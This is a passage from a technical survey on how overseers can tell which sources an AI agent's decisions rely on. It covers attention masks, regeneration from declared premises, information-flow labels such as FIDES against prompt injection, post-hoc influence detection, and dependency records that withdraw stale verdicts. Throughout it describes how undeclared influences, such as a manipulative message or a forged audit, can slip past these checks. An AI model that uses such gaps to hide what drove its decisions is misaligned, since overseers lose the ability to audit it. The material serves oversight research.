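The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the document, which is far too expensive to repeat for every document. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

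change in f ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here f is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of approving the release, and θ is the model's weights. L(z, θ) is the loss on the document z, and n is the number of training examples. The gradients ∇f and ∇L measure how f and L respond to small changes in the weights, and H measures the curvature of the average training loss. H⁻¹∇L divided by n estimates how the weights would shift if z were left out of training, and the dot product of ∇f with that shift estimates the change in f.

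The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum and that removing one document barely moves that minimum. Large models aren't trained fully to a minimum, and H has far too many entries to calculate exactly, so practical methods approximate it. To measure their accuracy, researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of its data and check how well the predicted outputs correlate with the retrained models' outputs. This is practical only for small models or short training runs, so a high correlation is weak evidence that a method is accurate for the full training of a large commercial model.

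Alternative support causes the same problem here as it does in the context. Suppose 40 web pages praise the auditing firm, all copied from one press release. Removing any single page would hardly affect the agent, so each page's estimated influence is near zero, and so is the sum of the estimates. Removing all 40 might make the agent reject the report. An overseer who learns that the press release was false would have to find the copies and test them as a group.

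A document can have a high influence score without being a premise. A page of approvals in the same style as the agent's could raise the probability of "safe to publish" even if it contained nothing about the firm.

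## Enforcing declared dependencies during generation

The methods so far look for a model's premises after it has answered. A system can instead control what the model reads while it writes each step. If the release agent can read only the audit report when it decides f ("this release is safe to publish"), no other document in its context can influence the decision. A record that names the report as the only source is then complete. The record may still be unsound, because the agent could ignore the report and approve every release.

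A system can limit what a step reads by blocking attention to part of the context, or by running the model again on a shorter context. It can also attach source labels to the model's output without limiting what the model reads.

### Hiding the question from the answer

Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to a sentence to measure its influence. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar block in normal operation to make a model's answer depend on its chain of thought. Without the block, the answer tokens can attend to both the question and the chain of thought, so the model may answer directly from the question, whatever its reasoning contains. CASE is meant to leave only the route from question (Z) to chain of thought (X) to answer (Y), written Z → X → Y.

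The model first writes its chain of thought with the question visible. When it generates the answer, the software sets the attention scores between answer tokens and question tokens to −∞ in all layers and heads, which makes the corresponding attention weights zero. The options in multiple-choice questions stay visible. For true-or-false questions, the software masks only 80% of the question's tokens, because the question contains the statement the model must judge.

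CASE also trains the model to follow its reasoning. Besides ordinary examples, the training data includes three altered kinds: a question paired with reasoning that leads to a different answer, a question with a false hint added but the reasoning unchanged, and reasoning with the question removed. The model learns only from the answer tokens in these altered examples, so it learns to follow the reasoning in them without learning to write such examples itself.

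Wang, Yao and colleagues prove a proposition about the mask. Let h_X stand for the network's internal states at the positions of the chain of thought. For any given h_X,

p(y | z, h_X) = p(y | h_X),

so the question has no further effect on the answer. The proof goes layer by layer. A masked position adds nothing to the output of attention, and every other operation in the network works on one position at a time. Information about the question can therefore reach the answer only through h_X or through earlier answer tokens.

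Four tests measure the effect. The first replaces the reasoning with dots, and the second cuts it short at successive sentences. The third substitutes reasoning that leads to another answer, and the fourth changes the question but keeps the reasoning. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Higher scores are better in the first three tests, and lower scores are better in the fourth.

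| Version | Accuracy | Dots | Cut short | Other reasoning | Other question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 |
| Training and mask | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 |

Across three models and four question sets, CASE raised a combined score for these tests by an average of 37% over the best competing method in each case. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 74.88% against 74.80%.

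The mask accounts for most of the improvement, but the first two tests favour it by design. With dots in place of the reasoning and the question hidden, the answer tokens can attend to little except the options, so many answers are bound to change. These changes show that the mask works, but they are only weak evidence that the model follows the argument in its reasoning. The third test is better evidence of that, and the original model already scored 0.962 on it.

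On StrategyQA's true-or-false questions, CASE raised Llama's accuracy from 60.8% to 76.6%, but the score for changing the question got worse, from 0.382 to 0.480. Masking the whole question raised that score to 0.650 and lowered accuracy to 71.4%. The researchers suggest that the model could no longer tell which statement to judge. A mask can therefore hide information that a step legitimately needs.

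CASE enforces one dependency, between the whole chain of thought and the answer. To enforce a justification graph, a system would need a separate mask for every step. *Native Parallel Reasoner* (2025) shows that masks this fine are possible. It has a model work on several steps in parallel and uses a mask to stop each step from reading the others. A similar mask could let f read only c, or only e and a, but the system would have to choose f's premises before the model wrote f.

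### What the internal states carry over

When a model processes a token, the software stores two lists of numbers for it in each layer, a key and a value, which later tokens use for attention. This store, called the KV cache, saves the software from reprocessing the whole context for every new token. But the network calculates a token's keys and values from all the context available to that token at the time. If the release agent writes c ("the external audit report is genuine") after reading the manager's reassuring message, the keys and values stored for c may contain information from the message. Hiding the message when the agent decides f doesn't remove that information.

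Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their proposition holds h_X fixed, and h_X can include anything the model read while it was reasoning. They count such information as having passed through the chain of thought, but an overseer sees only the words, so to the overseer it is an undeclared source.

A mask can close the gap if it covers every path. Let R_ℓ(t) be the set of positions whose tokens can influence the state at position t after ℓ layers. At the start, R₀(t) = {t}. Each layer adds whatever could influence the positions that t may attend to:

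R_{ℓ+1}(t) = R_ℓ(t) ∪ ⋃ R_ℓ(s), for every position s that t may attend to in layer ℓ + 1.

*Post-Boundary Bridge* (2026) proves that two inputs which agree on this set produce identical states at t. The weights may leave an allowed path unused, but they can't create a new one. In the release example, let m be the manager's message. If c can attend to m, and f can attend to c, then information from m can reach c in one layer and f in two, even if f can't attend to m directly. To keep m from influencing f, the mask must also stop c from attending to m, starting when the model first processes c.

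Experiments on cached states show that this kind of leak happens in practice. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) cached a passage that had followed a person's name in the prompt, then reused only the passage's cached states to answer a new question. The model could still produce 35 of 100 names. With a different prompt layout, none leaked. In *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), models retrieved a code from earlier in the text after the software had discarded the code's own keys and values, so the states of later tokens must have carried enough information to recover it.

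Neither experiment measures how much information leaks in CASE, but the test with dots gives some evidence. The dots come after the question and can attend to it, yet most answers still changed, so the dots can't have carried enough of the question to preserve those answers. Real words of reasoning might carry more.

### Generating a step again from its premises

Regeneration avoids leftover states by discarding the context and its cache. The system puts the text of the declared premises into a new prompt and has the model write the step again, so the manager's message is absent from both the prompt and the stored states.

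Editing the old cache takes less computation but doesn't achieve the same thing. *KVEraser* (2026) notes that the states before a deleted passage remain valid, while all those after it are contaminated. Erasing the passage exactly requires reprocessing everything after it. *KVEraser* trains a system to approximate the result with less computation, but the overseer must then test whether the passage still has any influence.

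Regeneration handles alternative justifications well. To check whether the audit report is enough for f, the system gives the model c alone. To check the build route, it gives the model e ("the binary matches the source") and a ("the signing key is valid"). Each run contains only one route, so the other can't mask its effect the way it does when an experimenter removes premises one at a time from the full context. The release example has four justifications, so it needs four calls, or several times that number if the model's output varies between runs. This method tests only routes that somebody has proposed and won't discover others.

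The wording of a premise can still carry undeclared information. Suppose the agent wrote c as "the report is genuine, and the people in charge are happy with it". The second half comes from the manager, and any new prompt that quotes c will include it. Even without that half, the agent may have called the report genuine only because the manager sounded confident. The system should therefore start from the original documents and regenerate each derived claim in order, first e from a and b, then f from e and a.

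The model's weights remain an undeclared source no matter how carefully the system builds the prompt. *Memory as a cache* (2026) describes a design in which deleting a passage leaves the stored memory exactly as if the model had never read it. In a test with small models trained to copy rare tokens from their context, deleting all the stored evidence lowered accuracy from about 60% to about 36%. The paper attributes roughly half of the remaining accuracy to the weights and the text immediately around the target, and the other half to stored memory of that same text.

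Regenerating f from the audit report alone would also leave the release agent with whatever it learned about the auditing firm in training. The overseer can get a baseline by running the agent with no premises. If the agent approves 90% of the time with the report and 85% without it, the report adds little, even though it is the only document on record.

Regeneration can also lower accuracy, because the old states may have held useful information that the text lacks. In *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), rebuilding cached states from the retained text lowered accuracy by 20 to 41 percentage points on historical questions that required several steps, while compacting the existing states made little difference. The loss was much smaller when Wang, Yao and colleagues deleted the question and had their trained model answer from its written reasoning alone. Accuracy fell from 94.4% with the mask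 to 93.8% on ARC-Easy, and from 86.8% to 85.6% on the harder ARC-Challenge, which is a difference of three and six questions respectively out of 500 in each set.

In that comparison, changing the question should have had no effect on the answer when the question was deleted, but the score for this test was 0.202 on ARC-Easy, against 0.002 with the mask. Wang, Yao and colleagues don't explain why. Random variation between runs may have contributed, and so may changes in the answer options, which stay visible. Until the cause is known, the scores are not good evidence that masking isolates the answer better than deletion does.

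### Choosing premises before drawing conclusions

Some systems build regeneration into every step. *Selection-Inference* (2022) uses one call to a language model to choose premises and another to draw a conclusion from them. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, developed the idea with separately trained models:

1. The selection model reads the question and a numbered list of statements. It outputs only numbers, such as "sent 3", so it can't invent a premise.
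2. The software copies the chosen statements into a new prompt.
3. The inference model reads only that prompt and writes one new statement, which the software adds to the list. It never sees the question, so it can't work backwards from a likely answer.
4. A third model decides whether the new statement is enough to answer the question. If so, it picks the closest answer option, this time without seeing the question. Otherwise the process repeats.

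The result is a record of the statements used in each inference. Creswell and Shanahan call a record *connected* if every premise is either given or derived earlier, and *valid* if each conclusion also follows logically from its premises. The design guarantees a connected record, but validity depends on the inference model, which can make mistakes.

Using 7-billion-parameter models, the system correctly answered 88.1% of ProofWriter questions and 78.1% of those in a set based on EntailmentBank, which covers school science. It can answer "unknown" if no inference settles the question within a fixed number of steps. When it gave any other answer to a ProofWriter question, it was almost always right.

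A chain of n steps takes 3n + 1 calls: n selections, n inferences, n checks and a final call to choose the answer. The build route in the release example has two steps, so it would need seven calls. Creswell and Shanahan also search for better chains by generating several candidates for each step and scoring them with another model, which multiplies the number of calls.

The selection model still reads everything. Suppose the release agent's context contains a failed test as well as the favourable audit, and the manager's message leads the selection model to pick only the audit. The inference model then derives f from c without reading the message. Apart from what the weights supply, the record includes everything the inference relied on, but it doesn't show why the selection model left out the failed test.

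### Formal proofs

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Lean, a widely used one, can also list the axioms a proof relies on. If the developers write the release rules in Lean, a model can try to prove f from a ("the signing key is valid"), b ("the build log is authentic") and those rules. If the proof passes, then a, b and the rules are sufficient for f, regardless of which model wrote the proof or how it found it.

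The checker can't determine whether the rules are sensible or the log is authentic. It also accepts proofs with unneeded premises, so passing shows that the premises are sufficient but not that each is necessary. To record the audit route as an alternative, the system needs a second proof that starts from c.

A checked proof establishes logical support but not causal reliance. The agent may have decided to approve the release because of the manager's message and only then looked for a proof. For some audits this doesn't matter. An overseer who wants to know whether f would still hold without the audit report can rely on a proof from a and b, as long as those premises and the rules hold. But the proof doesn't establish how the agent will decide on the next release if nobody asks it for a proof.

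### Labelling everything an agent has read

Agents read emails, web pages and files from many sources, and few of their tasks come with formal rules. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels all this data by source. FIDES is mainly meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document so that an agent will carry them out. It checks the labels before every tool call and blocks the call if they violate a policy.

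A label can record both whether data is trusted and who may read it. The model's output inherits the combined label of everything in its context. One untrusted item makes the output untrusted, and only people allowed to read every item may read the output. Like lineage in a database, the combined label doesn't distinguish premises that are needed together from alternatives that would each be enough alone.

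Suppose the release agent reads three documents in order, and the audit report has arrived by email from outside the company:

| Document | Its own label | Label on anything the agent writes next |
|---|---|---|
| Key check | Trusted; engineers, managers, auditors | Trusted; engineers, managers, auditors |
| Build log | Trusted; engineers, managers | Trusted; engineers, managers |
| Audit report | Untrusted; managers, auditors | Untrusted; managers |

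If the agent now writes e, the claim is untrusted and only managers may read it, although it follows from the key and the log alone. The agent can't send it to the engineers who produced the log. If the policy requires trusted data for publishing, the agent can't publish the release either. Every further document can only make the label stricter, which security researchers call label creep.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in groups of agents that share a task. The simulation tracked how labels spread over 20 tool calls, without running a language model. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share of calls carrying a sensitive label was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central coordinator than when agents communicated directly wherever the task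 required it. Using more agents reduced label creep, but even the best arrangement could not prevent it. Adding agents also makes monitoring harder, because the number of links in a fully connected group grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

FIDES slows it by keeping some data out of the model's context. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context has, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The release agent could forward the audit report to a manager this way without reading it. When the agent needs to know what the report contains, it can ask a separate model that has no tools and must reply in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy may then allow the agent to act on the reply, because a yes or no can't carry hidden instructions.

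That is a sensible defence against prompt injection but a poor safeguard against false evidence, because a single "yes" based on a forged audit report can get an unsafe release approved.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks that include prompt injection attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all the attacks. With the policies enforced, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1.

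The formal guarantee covers data that flows directly into a tool call, but not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent chooses to call. Costa and colleagues say that preventing such inferences would rule out too many useful actions. Other designs do address them. In *SPA* (2026), any action that depends on a condition also inherits the label of the data used to decide that condition. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a probabilistic guarantee for agent programs, which leaves out only what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

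### Narrowing the labels

An output often doesn't need everything in the context. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, use regeneration to find a less restrictive label:

1. Run the model on all the documents, C, to get an answer, y.
2. For each less restrictive label, take only the documents which that label covers, C′, and calculate how well the model predicts y from them.
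3. Choose a label for which the prediction is nearly as good as with all the documents.
4. Run the model again on the documents under that label, and return the new answer with the new label.

"Nearly as good" means

U(p(y | x, C)) − U(p(y | x, C′)) ≤ λ,

where x is the prompt, λ is a tolerance that the designer sets, and U is the negative of perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text.

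In the release example, the trusted documents are the key check, the build log and the manager's message. The agent would probably approve the release without the untrusted audit report, so the system regenerates the answer from the trusted documents alone and labels it trusted, which allows the agent to publish.

The last step makes the method safe. The second answer can't contain anything from the audit report, because the model never read it on that run. If the estimate in step 3 was wrong, the answer may be worse, but its label still covers every document the model read to produce it. The dropped documents still have a small indirect influence, because the system chose which ones to drop using an answer the model wrote after reading all of them.

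The search is practical because it goes through labels instead of every combination of documents. With 20 documents and two labels, it tests one smaller context instead of about a million. In tests on agent conversations, its label was less restrictive in more than 85% of cases than the label from a baseline that prompted the model to predict the right one. The search is guaranteed to find every suitable label only if extra documents never make the model worse at predicting y, and in practice they sometimes do.

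The manager's message is trusted, so it stays in the context with the key and the log, and the label can't show an overseer which of the three the approval depends on. Giving each document its own label would separate them, but the number of combinations to test would grow exponentially with the number of documents.

Other methods drop labels without generating the answer again. *GIF* (2026) slightly changes the numbers that represent each passage and measures how much the output probabilities shift. If a passage has little effect, its label need not spread to the output. *Sightline* (2026) warns that any method that drops inputs this way may miss a real influence, and is reliable only if its miss rate is also reported.

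### Detecting influence after the run

Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, take a different approach with NeuroTaint, which examines the log of a finished run. It checks whether an untrusted source influenced a sensitive action, such as sending an email, and counts three kinds of influence:

- Content from the source appears in the action, either copied or reworded.
- The source changes which action the agent takes, without any of its content appearing there.
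- The agent stores the content in memory and uses it in a later session.

To find reworded content, the software compares the meanings of the two texts. If it finds no match, it replaces the source with neutral text and, without rerunning the agent, asks a language model to predict whether the agent would still have taken the action.

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of which contain such influence. NeuroTaint achieved an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modelled on FIDES. It missed 13 cases and raised 16 false alarms, while the baseline missed 92 and raised 106.

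The comparison shows that recording the path from source to action detects influence poorly, but it is a weak test of FIDES. The baseline looks for known paths between tools, and it flagged nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its misses. Under the rules that Costa and colleagues describe, everything the agent wrote after reading an untrusted document would carry the untrusted label, so FIDES would probably produce many false alarms but few misses within a session. On InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two existing benchmarks that test for unsafe actions, NeuroTaint and the baseline had almost identical scores.

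Like other tests that remove single premises, NeuroTaint can miss alternative support because it replaces an action's sources one at a time. It would also treat a sound audit report and a misleading message alike if both came from untrusted sources and affected the decision.

### What each method guarantees

Only the proof checker certifies logical support. The other methods control or estimate which parts of the context could have influenced an output, and none of them accounts for premises stored in the weights.

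| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Masking only while the model answers | The answer doesn't read the hidden text directly | The hidden text can reach the answer through states computed earlier |
| Masking along every path | Hidden positions have no effect on the states behind the step | The wording of a visible premise may reflect hidden text |
| Regeneration from declared premises | The step reads no other text, and no old states | The premises may be badly chosen or worded, and the model may ignore them |
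| Formal proof checking | The premises and rules suffice for the conclusion | The rules may be wrong, and the model may have decided for other reasons |
| Combined labels, as in FIDES | The label covers all the data that the model read directly | The label soon covers almost everything, and the choice of tools can reveal information |
| Permissive labels with regeneration | The label covers every document used for the second answer | Documents with the same label can't be told apart |
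| NeuroTaint | Nothing, since it estimates influence from the log | It misses some influences and reports others that didn't occur |

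## Keeping a dependency record outside the model

Masks, regeneration and source labels control what a model can use at one step. An agent that works for months also has to find out which of its old conclusions have lost their support, and several systems from 2026 leave that job to a separate program. They share a basic design:

1. A language model reads each new message or tool result and turns it into claims, noting which earlier claims each one rests on.
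2. Ordinary code stores the claims and their dependencies. When a claim fails, the code follows the dependencies to find the conclusions it affects.
3. The agent's model reads back what still stands and uses it to answer or act.

Doyle's truth maintenance system worked with a problem solver that applied explicit rules, so the solver could report exactly which premises it had used. In the newer systems, a language model reads a text and writes down what it takes the dependencies to be. The record therefore contains the support the model declared, and code that follows it perfectly can still withdraw the wrong conclusions.

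### Checking a reply against the record

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu et al., 2026) describes a program that checks whether a model's next reply is still supported by what the conversation has established. A language model called the Interpreter assigns one or more of eight operations to each utterance, and the program's code then updates the dependency record.

| Operation | Main effect on the record |
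|---|---|
| Observe | Adds a claim with no premises |
| Hypothesize | Adds a claim along with the earlier claims that support it |
| Support | Adds a premise to an existing claim |
| Undermine | Adds an attack on a claim and marks the claim as weakened |
| Revise | Marks a claim as abandoned |
| Resolve | Marks a claim as resolved, by agreement or on someone's authority |
| Expand awareness | Adds a possibility that nobody had considered |
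| Question | Adds an open question to a queue |

The resulting dependency map also records who has committed to each claim and which possibilities the speakers find plausible, but the check uses only the dependencies and each claim's standing. It starts from the reply's claim in the map and follows the dependencies back as far as they go. The reply passes if every claim on the way is active or resolved. The check takes time proportional to the size of the map and needs no calls to a language model.

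The code finds what a retraction affects by following the same links in the opposite direction. Suppose the release agent concluded f ("this release is safe to publish") from c ("the external audit report is genuine"). If an engineer then says that the report is a forgery, the Interpreter marks c as abandoned, and any reply that asserts f or depends on it fails the check. In a conversation of 2,000 turns, a retraction query took less than a microsecond.

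The proofs by He and colleagues show that such a query returns exactly the claims with a recorded path to the withdrawn one. This guarantee covers only recorded dependencies. If the Interpreter recorded f with no premises, no path would lead from f to the report, and the check would still accept f after the report was withdrawn. The guarantee for replies also assumes that the software matched the reply to the right claim, and that an attacker can influence the reply but not the record or the conversation it comes from.

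The check has no rule against circular support. In one worked example, engineers suspect that a bug makes a website repeat its login requests, and that the repeated requests overload a shared data store. In the record, the second hypothesis rests on the first. When the engineers accept the second, the code also makes the first rest on the second. The first is still active and the second is now resolved, so both pass the check. In Doyle's system, at least one of them would need a justification that doesn't lead back to itself.

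### Supplied and extracted updates

The question-answering tests run by He and colleagues have two versions. In one, the benchmark gives the code each update in structured form. In the other, GPT-4o has to extract every update from the text.

The FactConsolidation benchmark presents a long stream of numbered facts in which later facts replace 35% to 40% of the earlier ones. Some questions require one current fact, while others, such as naming the capital of the country where a sport began, require a chain of several. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when it was given the updates.

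| What the model reads | One fact needed | Several facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| As much of the stream as fits | 39.5% | 5.2% |
| The 50 most relevant facts | 70.8% | 6.5% |
| The 50 most relevant facts that still stand | 98.0% | 22.8% |
| Standing facts linked to the question | 97.0% | 71.5% |

The whole gain on questions that need one fact comes from leaving out replaced facts. Questions that need several facts gain most from the last step, in which the code starts from a name in the question and follows links from fact to fact. Following links is a better way to find evidence, but it has little to do with retraction.

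In ReviseQA, a model re-evaluates a conclusion after each of seven edits to the premises. GPT-4o got all seven right in 16.1% of scenarios unaided, 24.2% with ordinary retrieval and 34.8% with the dependency record. The record gives the model the right premises, but the model still has to reason from them correctly.

Extracting the updates from text made little difference to accuracy on these two benchmarks. Accuracy after the first two edits on ReviseQA changed by at most 2.3 percentage points, and accuracy on the two shorter FactConsolidation streams changed by at most 1.5. When an edit to a ReviseQA problem removed a premise that the conclusion depended on, GPT-4o recorded a removal in 4,355 of 4,361 cases.

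Each change in both benchmarks appears in a plain sentence, whereas people in conversation hint, hesitate and change their minds mid-sentence. On the engineers' 13-turn conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 chose exactly the right operations for 63% of utterances and GPT-4o for 52%, even with a summary of the current record in the prompt. Newer models may do better. On BEAM, a set of long open-ended conversations, the extracted record raised the average score from 0.202 to 0.249 for questions whose evidence a later message had revised. It made no significant difference for questions whose evidence had not been revised.

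A separate test ran the retraction query on 64 scenarios with the dependencies already supplied. Following every link found exactly the right dependents in all 64 scenarios, while following links for only one step did so in 13. GPT-4o also found exactly the right dependents in all 64 when it read only the relevant chain, and in 61 when it read the full record of about 51,000 tokens. For chains of this size, the main advantages of code are therefore speed and repeatability.

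### Withdrawing a verdict when its reasons fail

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that publish software and other items and remember which ones have passed verification. In one example, an agent verifies a library that uses a certain model, and a key vouches for that model. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory returns the verdict that the library passed, which was true at the time, but nothing about the key, because neither the request nor the stored verdict mentions it.

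The paper's system, Tether, deals with this by recording dependencies when the agent reaches a verdict. The documents that show what the verdict depends on are usually in front of the agent at that point, so the language model that writes the memory lists the verdict's dependencies and their exact versions alongside it. Before each later request, the code searches the whole store and withdraws every passing verdict that depends, directly or indirectly, on an item that has failed. The agent then sees these verdicts as unsettled and can run the verification again.

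The code also withdraws a verdict when a newer version of anything the verdict depends on appears in the record, because the older version may no longer be safe. For this reason, it withdrew 9.6% of the passing verdicts on items that were still sound. A fresh check doesn't clear the withdrawal, so the agent has to verify the item again each time it comes up.

To test the system, the researchers built FALLOUT, a generator of long simulated histories in software, research and manufacturing. Simulated users paste documents, ask for items to be published and sometimes report a failure. These reports always come at least five sessions after the verdicts they undermine. Every memory system receives the same recorded conversations. An item passes only if it is sound and everything it depends on also passes.

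The main test covered 2,903 publishing decisions and used GPT-6 Luna in every role. The middle column shows how often the agent published an item when something the item depended on had failed.

| Memory | Unsafe items published | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
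| Separate facts, with every verdict withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

The memory of separate facts is Tether without the dependencies, so the fall from 62% to 0.3% comes from recording and using dependencies. Tether also needed 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. Withdrawing every verdict after any failure was just as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks. Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti are existing memory systems. A-Mem and Graphiti did fairly well mainly because the agent didn't rely on them and rechecked most items.

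Retrieving more records would not have been enough to fix the memory of separate facts. When the retrieved records contained nothing about the failure and the agent decided without a check, it published 645 of 657 unsafe items. When the records mentioned the failed item, it still published 199 of 318. In those cases, the agent had information about the failure but often didn't connect it to the item it was about to publish.

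Wang, Wu and colleagues tried two other ways of using the dependencies. Showing the agent the records behind each verdict, instead of withdrawing the verdict, raised the rate of unsafe publications to 2.6%. Saving each withdrawal in the store as a new verdict raised the rate to 2.0%, because the model that maintains the memory later treated those values as if somebody had reported them. A designer should therefore store only what the sources reported and recompute the current standing each time the agent reads the record.

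### When the reasons and the verdict arrive apart

In the main test, the user always stated the dependencies in the same message that asked for the verification. Real documents are less orderly, so in a smaller set of 20 histories, some of the dependencies came up in a separate session, either one verification session before the verdict or two after it. The table shows the share of unsafe items published when something upstream had failed.

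| Memory | Same session | Dependencies earlier | Dependencies later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate facts | 57.5% | 58.9% | 62.5% |
| A-Mem | 1.8% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| Graphiti | 3.0% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Tether | 0.6% | 9.4% | 22.1% |

Tether's record contained all the dependencies that came with the verdict, 84% of those that came earlier and 66% of those that came later, and it contained no false ones. A dependency that comes later has to be added to a verdict already in the store, which may not be in the model's context. The agent published 1 of 370 unsafe items when the record contained every link between the item and the failure, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

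A-Mem and Graphiti look safer here because the agent rechecked more than 90% of the items. When the researchers told the agent to publish anything its memory showed as passing, it published 37% of the unsafe items with A-Mem, 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether. The paper recommends verifying everything if a single unsafe publication would be unacceptable and the dependencies may be incomplete.

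A weaker model also leaves gaps in the record. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B maintained the memory and acted on it, Tether published 30% of the unsafe items, compared with 78% for a memory of separate facts. About half of Tether's mistakes involved a missing dependency. In the other half, the model had never recorded the original failure, so even perfect dependencies would have had nothing to propagate.

The same problem arose with real security advisories for Go libraries. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked the agent to check again, Tether published none of the items that depended on an affected library, while the memory of separate facts published 62%. But when the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, as a range of version numbers, both memories left most of the affected libraries marked as passing. Tether still held back the items that depended on them, but only as a precaution,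 because newer versions were on record. Without that precaution, it would have published 54%.

### When propagation changes the answer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, test propagation using dependencies from the benchmark's annotations, so none can be lost during extraction. Each of their 100 cases contains one chain of three memories, in which the first supports the second and the third uses the second. When new evidence replaces the first memory, the code marks the second as needing verification and the third as useful only for questions about the past.

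PACMI made 3 errors in 300 final answers. With propagation turned off it made 11, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.0574). The system labelled every memory correctly, but the correct labels follow directly from the graph it was given, so this shows only that the code works. Removing a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question had a much larger effect, raising errors from 3 to 50 on the 100 questions that contained one.

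Propagation probably mattered little because the new evidence was usually in the model's input anyway. Each case has only six old memories, and the five items the model reads included the new evidence 98.7% of the time. In FALLOUT, news of a failure is often far from the request. An external record is therefore most useful to an agent with a large memory, whose retrieval is likely to miss the reason a conclusion failed.

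PACMI also shows why a system should keep the text of a claim after retracting it. PACMI changes a memory's status but not its text, and it answered all questions about the past correctly. A method that had a language model rewrite outdated memories answered only 42% of them correctly.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rejoin a team after an absence. When an agent returns, a model compares each saved item with what happened in the meantime. For example, a change of destination can make a saved train recommendation useless even if nobody has mentioned the train. On part of the STALE benchmark, TRACE scored 58.9%, while three methods that used fewer tokens scored 33.3% or less. CUPMem, which updates its memory as messages arrive, scored 80.6% but used about four times as many tokens as TRACE. On another benchmark, where later messages explicitly replaced old facts,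 TRACE had no consistent advantage.

### Records that require every premise

In the release example, f still holds after the audit report is withdrawn because the key and the build log also support it. Grounded Continuation, Tether and PACMI can't represent this in a single record for f, because each stores one list of dependencies per claim, and the failure of any dependency on the list counts against the claim.

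In Grounded Continuation, this has the odd effect that extra evidence makes a claim easier to overturn. Suppose the agent first concludes f from c, then finds that e ("the binary matches the source") and a ("the signing key is valid") also support f. Once the Interpreter records them with the Support operation, f needs c, e and a. If the agent also records the repeated tests, d, as support, the record keeps f only when all four original assumptions hold. That is one of the 16 possible combinations, although f has logical support in ten.

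Another conversation that He and colleagues work through contains a case like this. A team chooses a design for a shared document editor, and the record lists four reasons: the design works with the team's existing editor, allows offline editing, fits the existing servers and handles current use. If the team withdrew the offline-editing reason, the check would reject the design, although the other three reasons might well be enough to justify it. The theorem about retraction would still hold, because it covers every claim with a path to the withdrawn premise, whether or not the claim has other support.

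The strict rule is correct for software components, because a library that includes a compromised part is unsafe however good its other parts are. FALLOUT uses this rule to decide which items pass, so Tether's results don't show what would happen to conclusions with alternative support. In the release example, Tether would withdraw f along with the audit report. This would matter little if the agent could verify the release again in a few seconds, but a great deal if it had to commission another audit. PACMI would mark f as needing verification. None of its test cases has more than one path to a claim.

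Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, use a small example to calculate the loss from withdrawing too much. An agent has three projects: software that may already be finished, an audit that needs a valid receipt, and a release that needs both the finished software and the valid receipt. The software is finished with probability 1/2, and the receipt is independently valid with probability 1/2. The loss from a wrong decision is 1/4 for the software, 1/4 for the audit and 1/2 for the release. The agent knows whether the software is finished and whether the receipt is valid, and then learns that the receipt is now invalid, whatever its earlier state.

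| What the agent does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Keeps its old plan | 1/4 |
| Withdraws both the receipt and the finished software | 1/8 |
| Withdraws only the receipt | 0 |

Withdrawing everything is better than ignoring the news, but half the time the agent repeats work it had already finished.

A designer can work around the strict rule by storing a separate record for each route. Grounded Continuation allows several records of the same claim, so one copy of f could depend on the audit and another on the build evidence. But the check starts from one record chosen in advance, so the software would have to try the other copy when the first failed. Every conclusion drawn from f would need copies too. In the example of 20 platforms and two laboratories, "all platforms passed" would need more than a million copies, one for each environment in its ATMS label.

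### Searching for other support

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, a system that checks for other support before it withdraws a claim. A language model proposes dependencies between claims in the conversation, then checks whether each later claim would still hold if the earlier one failed and all other evidence stayed the same. The dependency is strict if the later claim would fail, and weak if it would become doubtful or still hold because of other support. If the later claim would be unaffected, the system drops the dependency.

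When a strict premise of a claim fails, the model searches the current record for other, independent evidence and keeps the claim if that evidence is enough to support it. The search excludes the claim itself, circular arguments and anything on the failed path.

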